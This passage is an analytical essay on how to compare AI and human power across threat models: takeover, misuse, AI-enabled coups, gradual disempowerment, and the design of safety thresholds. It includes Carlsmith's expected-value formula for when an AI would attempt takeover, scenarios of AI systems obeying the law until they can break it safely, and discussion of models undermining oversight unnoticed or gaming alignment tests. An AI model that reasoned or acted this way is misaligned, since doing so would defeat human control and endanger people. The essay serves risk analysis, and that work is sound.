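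One critic replied that an AI only has to be better than humans to defeat humanity, not omnipotent. The critic imagined a future in which AI runs factories, laboratories, the media and much of the military, and argued that such an AI might not even need to be superintelligent. Others objected that Ball's reasoning would also show that humans could never cause human extinction. They added that capital and prediction are odd obstacles to choose, since companies already use AI to make money and forecast complex systems.

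A more sympathetic reader thought the critics had missed Ball's point. In this reader's view, Ball is asking how far intelligence turns into useful work, and some tasks may be too difficult for any amount of intelligence. The reader suggested that this might be true of some biological threats but was clearly false of persuading people or escaping from a company's computers.

If a plan has 20 independent steps that must all succeed, it works 12% of the time when each step has a 90% chance of success, and 82% of the time when each has a 99% chance. Ball has a strong case if something other than intelligence, such as a shortage of money or time, keeps the chance of success at each step low. His critics have a strong case if more intelligence raises the chance at every step, or if the AI can repair its plan whenever a step fails.

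Intelligence has limits. It is no advantage in noughts and crosses, which most adults can play perfectly, and it is little help in forecasting the weather on a particular day three months from now, because tiny measurement errors grow until they make the forecast useless. But people can build roofs to protect themselves from weather they can't predict. Similarly, an expert pinball player can't foresee the ball's whole path but keeps it within reach of the flippers. An unpredictable system is much less of an obstacle to someone who can keep watching and adjusting than to someone whose plan depends on a precise forecast.

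The critic's imagined future is also closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's view than to the idea of an all-powerful intelligence. An AI that runs factories and armies is dangerous largely because people have put it in charge of them. The disagreement is then about whether people would give an AI that control and whether they could take it back, which depends on institutions as much as on AI.

### Is intelligence like money?

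AISafety.info's list of routes to power is based on the view that intelligence is unusually fungible, because an actor can use it to get most other resources. An intelligent actor can earn money, learn new skills and find allies, then use each of these to get more of the others.

If this is right, Baldwin's objection to adding up political resources applies only partly to intelligence. A clever player at a poker table with a hand suited to bridge might see the problem and go find a game of bridge. Tanks don't help their owner adapt in this way when they turn out to be the wrong resource for a war.

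An AI system that earned money might also be able to rent more computers and run more copies of itself, each with all the skills of the original. A human expert who gets rich can hire assistants but has to find and train them first.

Human history supports this view only in part. Intelligence gave humans power over chimpanzees, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that modern humans differ very little biologically from their distant ancestors, who could not change the climate or fly. Most of the difference comes from knowledge and tools that people built up over thousands of years. Intelligence was necessary for that progress, but it didn't give anyone such power quickly. One reply is that AI models start with much of this knowledge because they learn from what people have written. But much practical knowledge isn't written down, and an AI would still need machines, materials and time for experiments.

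Differences among people also give only weak support to the view that greater intelligence brings greater power. The most intelligent people rarely govern countries, and those who do usually have other advantages, such as charm, ambition or family connections. Defenders of the view answer that humans differ little in intelligence, so other advantages decide who gains power, and that a much larger gap would matter more. This is plausible, but the main example of such a gap is the one between humans and chimpanzees, and it is hard to generalize from one case.

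An actor also can't get everything directly through intelligence. A state that distrusts an AI system may refuse to trade with it at any price, and an ally may care more about shared history than a clever offer. Intelligence is probably more fungible than tanks or oil, but an actor using it still needs others who are willing to sell, listen or join.

### Machines larger than humans

People who doubt that AI could surpass humanity often say that intelligence is not one-dimensional, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. The best reply is *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017), an April Fools' parody that offers seven mock proofs that no machine could ever be larger than a human.

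One of the proofs is that "human-level largeness" is meaningless because it could refer to height, weight, volume, or the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height. Any future machine will surely be larger than humans on some of these measures and smaller on others, so nobody should worry about larger machines. Garfinkel and colleagues concede in a footnote that lamp posts already exceed human size "in narrow dimensions".

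The joke works because a container ship is longer, heavier and wider than a person, and so obviously larger. The parody therefore refutes the inference that because intelligence has many parts, an AI could never surpass humans.

It doesn't show that AI systems are like container ships. A system that is far better than people at maths but worse at reading a picture is more like the lamp post. Measures of size also go together for physical reasons. An object that doubles in every direction must have eight times the volume, but a model that gets better at maths need not get better at winning trust.

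Being larger in every way also does not determine who has power. A blue whale is larger than a person by any ordinary measure, but people nearly wiped out blue whales in the twentieth century.

Another of the seven proofs is that a human and a machine together will always be larger than the machine alone. This parodies the idea that people can stay ahead of AI by working with it. As a point about size it is absurd, since a person adds almost nothing to a ship's size. But allies matter a great deal in a conflict. People who could rely on most of the world's AI systems would be much better placed against one hostile system than people without them.

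AGI Friday's *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* uses the parody to defend worries about AI. It accepts that chimpanzees may be smarter than humans in a few specific ways, but argues that these advantages stopped mattering at some point, even if nobody could say exactly when.

The philosopher Kenny Easwaran helped to develop that argument but disagrees with part of it. He expects even very capable AI systems to keep doing some things that look stupid and harm their own aims. They may learn to avoid tasks they are bad at, as people learn to turn on the light before entering a dark room. But a system that attempts something very big will run into some of those tasks anyway. Easwaran thinks the danger of human extinction remains, but that a disaster would probably look stranger than the usual story, in which the AI solves every problem smoothly.

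## What a single measure of power does to AI threat models

A threat model describes who or what could cause a harm, by which steps, and what could stop it. Writers on dangerous AI use several threat models, which differ in who acts. In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes. In misuse, a small group uses AI to do serious damage. People who control AI could also use it to seize power in a country, and humanity could lose its influence gradually without anyone planning it.

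Comparing the power levels of AI and humanity encourages people to wrongly conclude either that an AI system can't cause a catastrophe because it is weaker than humanity, or that it would win any contest because it is more intelligent than people.

### What an AI takeover requires

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith breaks the case for expecting a takeover into six claims about the years up to 2070:

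1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that have advanced abilities, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from having power over people.
2. People will have strong incentives to build and use such systems.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that sometimes do but still look attractive to use.
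4. Some of these systems will seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. This will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. That will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith gave each claim a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. His figures were 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which multiply to about 5%. A year later he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

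The fourth claim is about the capacity to harm, and the fifth is about the capacity to control outcomes. Carlsmith gave the fifth only a 40% chance even if the fourth came true, so he thought humans would probably keep control after a trillion dollars of damage. A single power level for AI can't express this, because the level would have to be high enough to cause the damage but too low to take over.

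His first claim requires AI systems to outperform the best humans only at some set of tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy, engineering or persuasion.

Carlsmith also explains why a takeover would differ from an accident. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread, whereas an AI system seeking power would work against the people trying to stop it. Its success would depend on their strength as well as its own abilities. If governments and companies were better at detecting and resisting such behaviour in 2035 than in 2030, an AI system that could have taken over in 2030 might fail in 2035 with the same capabilities.

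He finds the comparison with chimpanzees suggestive but "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they have never controlled what happens to mice. They also did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people choose how to build AI systems and what to let them do. An AI system that outperforms the best individual workers may still not outperform large organizations equipped with the best technology, including other AI systems.

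Another well-known argument for taking takeover seriously applies even if AI is no more intelligent than people. It assumes a model that can do whatever a person working remotely can do. Training such a model takes far more computing than running it, so the computers that trained it could then run many copies. One estimate, for a model built around 2036, is several hundred million copies for about a year. That would be over 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces and equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to pay for more computers. If they all turned against humans, the argument goes, the outcome would depend on the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of humans.

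This is close to a pure power-level argument, and a good reply to anyone who thinks that AI is harmless until it becomes superintelligent. But it adds up the copies as if they were all on one side. That they would coordinate against humanity is an explicit assumption, and the question of why they would is left for later. If many of them worked for people instead, the total would be a poor measure of the threat, just as the total number of soldiers in Europe in 1914 was a poor measure of either side's strength.

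Even a united population of AI systems would have to turn its numbers into control. For example, it would need computers that nobody could switch off and some way to resist an army. The argument includes reasons to think it could get these, partly with help from human allies, but the number of copies doesn't measure how hard that would be.

### When the details stop mattering

The best reason for using a single measure is that a large enough lead would make most of these details unimportant. An AI system far ahead of all its rivals in persuasion, science, weapons, hacking and everything else that mattered would rank first whatever weights someone chose. If one route to control failed, it could try another. We wouldn't need to know which route it would take, just as we don't need to know how Carlsen will win at chess. Tarsney's result that almost every goal favours nearly absolute power supports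 the same conclusion.

*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (Carlsmith, 2024) shows how heavily the classic argument for AI takeover relies on a lead of this size. The argument assumes that some AI systems will be able to take over very easily, by many routes and with almost no risk of failure. Such a system would need only a slight preference for being in charge to try. If it was unwilling to lie or kill, it could look for a route that avoided both. It could also ignore the consequences of failing.

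If takeover is harder, its decision depends on five things:

- how much it values the best outcome it could get without attempting a takeover
- how much it values the world it would control if it succeeded
- how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way
- how likely it is to succeed
- how bad failure would be for it

A simple formula can combine these. Let B be the value to the AI of the best peaceful outcome, S the value of a successful takeover (after subtracting whatever it dislikes doing on the way), and F the value of a failed attempt. If p is its chance of success, an attempt is worth pS + (1 − p)F on average. If B lies between F and S, the attempt is better than the peaceful outcome only if

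p > (B − F) / (S − F)

Suppose a successful takeover is worth 100 to an AI system and a failed one is worth 0. If the peaceful outcome is worth 90, the system should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 90%. If the peaceful outcome is worth 10, a chance of 11% is enough. A weak system that gets little from cooperating may therefore be more likely to attempt a takeover than a strong one that gets a lot.

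The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI system that has to make at least one paperclip and takes over the world to make sure it has. Suppose the system is already 99.9% certain that the paperclip exists, and that someone would destroy the paperclip if a takeover failed. A takeover with a 99% chance of success would then lower the chance of having a paperclip from 99.9% to 99%. Carlsmith uses a similar case to show how easy a takeover has to be before such a trivial goal could justify one.

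AISafety.info links an AI's switch from obeying humans to seizing control with how strong the AI is. In Carlsmith's framework, no particular level of strength marks the switch, because it depends on what the AI wants and what it has to lose. People can influence both. For example, when an AI has only a few routes to takeover, even fairly crude training against deception might block some of them.

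One reader of Carlsmith's essay was less hopeful, and expected such AI systems to place almost no value on peaceful outcomes because their goals would share so little with ours. B would then be close to F in the formula, and even a small chance of success would justify an attempt. The reader also expected these systems to choose plans that looked harmless but improved their chances of succeeding later.

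A critic of takeover arguments objects to a different assumption, that AI will jump from roughly powerless to unstoppable. If AI systems improve gradually, each may spend a long time among people and other AI systems that can fight back. War is destructive and risky, so a system that wanted more resources might do better to sell its work and buy them. The critic also doubts that all AI systems would unite against all humans. A war between two alliances, each containing both people and AI systems, seems at least as likely. And if humans became too weak to threaten AI systems, the systems would have less reason to attack them.

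Others replied that AI systems could obey the law while they gained money and trust, then break it once they could do so safely. By then, people might have nothing to sell that AI systems would buy, but people would still occupy valuable land. Groups of people in this position have often fared badly, even when the stronger groups around them were divided.

The critic answered that most societies don't rob people who are too old to work, because everyone benefits from secure property. AI systems that expected newer models to overtake them would have a similar reason to protect the property of the weak. This is a fair point about incentives, but the comparison makes AI seem safer than it should. Old people can vote, they have younger relatives who care about them, and nearly everyone who might rob them expects to be old one day.

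The disagreement is partly about the size of the lead. The critic's case is strongest while many actors can still resist, and the classic argument is strongest if one system, or a united group of them, can defeat everyone else. Either side could accept the other's conclusion about the situation the other has in mind.

### Misuse by a small group

A small group that wants to kill many people needs far fewer resources than an AI system that wants to rule them. Terrorists have often done great damage without achieving their goals. Help from AI could make such a group more dangerous even if its total resources remained tiny compared with any state's.

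AI helps a group most when it supplies something the group lacks. Suppose an attack requires five independent steps. The group has a 90% chance of completing each of the first four, but only a 1% chance at the last, because none of its members has the necessary expertise. Its overall chance is about 0.7%. An AI model that raised the chance at each of the four easier steps to 99% would increase the overall chance only to about 1%. A model that instead raised the chance at the hard step to 50% would increase it to about 33%.

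The more helpful model in this example may not be the one that scores higher on general tests, so developers run "uplift" studies, which measure how much better people do at a dangerous task with a model than with other sources of information. This resembles Dahl's comparison of what happens with and without an actor's intervention.

The number of groups matters too. If 200 groups each have an independent 0.1% chance of success in a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 18%, even though none of them would rank near the top in power.

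### Catastrophe without an AI that plans

Carlsmith's argument concerns AI systems that make plans and understand the value of power. One response is that systems that can do neither, but are extremely good at carrying out tasks, could cause a catastrophe sooner. The people using them would do the planning. The malware Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, had no aims of its own. It worked because its makers had spent years choosing the target and studying the equipment.

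A person and an AI system together still have all the abilities on Carlsmith's list, but dividing the abilities between them affects how one could prevent the harm. A test for hidden aims in a model will find nothing if all the aims belong to its user. But the user has to give the model instructions, which can leave evidence for the company that runs it, and one person can supervise only a limited number of systems at once.

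A catastrophe can happen without anyone planning it. If many hospitals and power companies relied on the same AI system, one fault in it could harm many people at once, much as an earthquake does. Yet the system would come last in any contest for control, because it wouldn't be competing for it.

### Seizure of power by people who control AI

Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, published *AI-Enabled Coups* in 2025. The paper examines how a head of state, a military official or the leader of an AI company could use advanced AI to take over a country. The plotters would have to gain and keep control of the state against opposition from the rest of the government, the armed forces, the courts and the public.

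Today even dictators need soldiers and civil servants to carry out their orders, and any of these people can refuse. AI systems that could replace them would remove this obstacle. Suppose a plot requires the cooperation of 50 officers, each with an independent 95% chance of cooperating. The chance that all 50 will cooperate is about 8%. If AI systems that always obey the plotters replace 40 of the officers, only ten people can refuse, and the chance that all ten will cooperate is about 60%, even if the army is no stronger than before.

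Forethought describes three ways AI could make coups more likely. An institution's AI workforce could be loyal to its leader rather than to the law. AI systems could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect. A few people could have exclusive access to AI that is better than any human expert at designing weapons, planning strategy or hacking. Forethought stresses that all three require systems far more capable than those of 2025.

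Comparing strength is most useful for exclusive access, because the danger depends on how far the plotters are ahead of everyone else. But even in that case, each side's total strength may not decide the outcome. Forethought notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when the plotters could prevent other forces from intervening.

Comparing AI's power with humanity's hides the danger that some people will use AI to seize power over others. An AI system that did exactly what its owner wanted would never take over by itself, but it would be an ideal tool for an owner who wanted to. AI could also help the new rulers stay in power, because they could use it to replace even the supporters who had helped them.

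Most of Forethought's proposals would divide control over AI without making it less capable. Governments could buy military AI systems from several independent suppliers, for example, and ensure that nobody commands enough of them to stage a coup. Companies could let several independent organizations use their best models and audit the models for secret loyalties.

### Losing influence without losing a fight

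*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a danger that doesn't require anyone to defeat humanity. It argues that people influence governments, the economy and culture partly through deliberate acts like voting, and partly because all three depend on human work. Companies need employees and customers, and governments need taxpayers. In the United States, workers receive about 60% of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP.

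If AI systems did most of the work, most of the money now paid in wages would no longer go to workers. A government that got most of its revenue from taxing AI companies would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted. A company that kept people in charge of its decisions might lose business to one that didn't. As AI companies grew richer, they could spend more on changing laws and public opinion, which would make these changes harder to stop.

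People could lose influence in this way while getting richer. Suppose people's total income doubles from 100 to 200 while the economy grows from 100 to 10,000. Their share of the economy falls from 100% to 2%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. They distinguish it from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet their basic needs, perhaps because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

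A power level based on people's total resources would rise in this example, while one based on their share would fall. If prices stay the same, the total shows how much food people can buy, but the share is a better guide to how much they can influence what the economy produces.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies AI dangers by several properties instead of one. It describes gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents, and does not specify how competent the AI systems are. So this danger may not begin at any particular level of ability. People might still be able to switch the AI systems off at every stage, but any company that did so alone would lose out to its competitors.

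*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume that technological progress continues uninterrupted while humans lose their influence. But mass unemployment might lead to strikes, new laws or the election of a government that restricts AI. Kulveit and colleagues reply that people may struggle to organize such resistance because economic, political and cultural pressures reinforce one another.

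Norway offers some reason for hope. It remains a healthy democracy even though its government gets a great deal of money from oil and gas, which it could collect without pleasing most voters. But Norway was democratic before it found oil. It also still needs its people to work, as every democracy so far has, so we don't know what would happen to one that didn't.

### One comparison with several rankings

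The following table compares three imaginary actors. Changing their details could change the conclusions. The AI agents are "misaligned", meaning they have aims their developers did not intend.

| | Small group with AI help | AI company | Large population of misaligned AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Outcome sought** | One deadly attack | A law that favours the company | Lasting control of a country |
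| **People affected** | Thousands in one city | Everyone the law covers | Everyone in the country, and perhaps beyond |
| **Resources** | Twenty members, some money and a public AI model | Money, expertise and access to officials | A million copies that are excellent at computer work but control few machines |
| **Missing steps** | Technical skill, and keeping the plan secret | Enough votes in the legislature | Secure computers, agreement among the copies, and control of the police and army |
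| **Opposition** | Police and intelligence agencies | Rival companies, campaigners and sometimes voters | Developers, governments and other AI systems |
| **Reversibility** | The deaths are permanent, but the group controls nothing afterwards | A later legislature can repeal the law | Very hard to reverse once the agents can resist |

If all three tried to carry out a deadly attack in a city, the small group might well have the best chance of success. Its members are there in person and willing to kill, while the company's employees would refuse or call the police, and the AI agents would first have to find someone to act for them. If all three wanted to change a law, the company would be the most likely to succeed, because it can talk openly to legislators and has a recognized interest in the subject. The AI agents would probably have the best chance of disrupting computer networks in many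 countries at once.

The actors are harder to rank on governing a country for ten years. The agents are numerous enough to do a government's paperwork, and the company has legal standing and some public trust, but neither has an army. It may be best to put the small group below both and not rank the agents and the company against each other.

Both of the mistakes about AI and humanity are easy to make here. The small group is far weaker than the city's police force, let alone humanity, but it could still kill thousands of people. The AI agents may be more intelligent than every member of the legislature, but they can't vote in it. Anyone who ranked the agents as most powerful and set priorities by that ranking would wrongly tell the police to worry more about the agents than about the small group.

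If the agents gained reliable human allies, large numbers of robots and the trust of legislators, they might rank first for every outcome discussed here. A single measure would then put the actors in the right order, but it still wouldn't show that the agents had become dangerous in a street, where they used to be helpless.

### Separate thresholds for separate dangers

AI companies' safety frameworks mostly describe particular abilities that would make a model dangerous, instead of using a single measure of power. They also describe the protections that the company should have in place before a model gains those abilities. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) deals separately with misalignment in high-stakes settings, the automation of AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic has one threshold for models that could automate AI research and another for those that could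 help develop novel biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's 2025 frameworks also set separate levels for different dangers, including cyberattacks.

Separate ratings can change for different reasons. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on a personal blog, the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It kept the risk from automated research at "low" but was less sure of this, because its models had reached the top of its best tests. Its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons also got worse after it found that one of its protective filters had had a gap for eleven months, which made the models riskier without making them more capable.

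Some laws still use a single number. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A California law from 2025 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

The amount of computing used to train a model is a convenient measure because a company can estimate it before training begins, and nobody has to agree on how to test for dangerous abilities. A threshold based on it also exempts small developers who have little chance of building a leading model. The European threshold mainly determines which models deserve a closer look, since a developer can argue that a model above it is not a systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below it as one.

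Training compute would be a poor measure of danger on its own because, like military spending, it measures inputs rather than results. If better methods tripled training efficiency each year, then after two years a developer could match an earlier 10²⁶-operation model with only about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations. The new model would fall below the California threshold despite being just as capable. A small model trained specifically on biology might also be more useful to a weapon-maker than a much larger one trained mostly on novels and computer code.

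### What "limited capabilities" has to mean

METR, a research organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has reviewed two parts of Anthropic's August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, considered the claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. Their best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

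The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly brief and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review or remove parts of it, but made no redactions.

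The "limited capabilities" here are specific ones, since these models were among the most capable in the world overall. Much of Anthropic's case rests on the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine the company's oversight without being noticed. A model could be very good at mathematics and still be bad at undermining oversight unnoticed.

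Someone who judges a model safe because of its limited capabilities therefore needs to specify several things:

- the model and the date
- the harm in question, and the step towards it that the model can't complete
- the tools and access that the model has, and how many copies are running
- who is watching it, and what they could do in time to stop it
- how they tested the missing ability, and whether the model could have hidden it

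Suppose a model would need a week of unobserved work to do serious damage inside a company. It would be safe in a company whose monitors reliably detect such work within a day, but could be dangerous in one that gives it the same access and checks its work once a month. The weakness METR found in Anthropic's monitoring therefore matters even if the risk was low in July, because Anthropic will depend much more on its monitors once models gain the abilities they now lack.

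METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) used much more non-public information. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. These conclusions are compatible because an early warning threshold is useful only if models cross it before they become dangerous.

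Judgements like these can quickly go out of date. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also from METR, found that the abilities most useful for AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. If a model is safe only because it lacks some ability, its developer needs to know when a later model gains that ability.

Watching for misbehaviour may not be enough to tell whether AI systems are safe. Carlsmith pointed out in 2021 that more capable systems would be better at predicting which misbehaviour people would notice, so a fall in visible incidents could mean that the systems had become safer or that they had become better at avoiding notice. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the researcher Ajeya Cotra writes that researchers still have no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI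 systems might try to undermine human control. She adds that it is hard to tell whether models do well on alignment tests because they are aligned or because they learned in training to game the tests.
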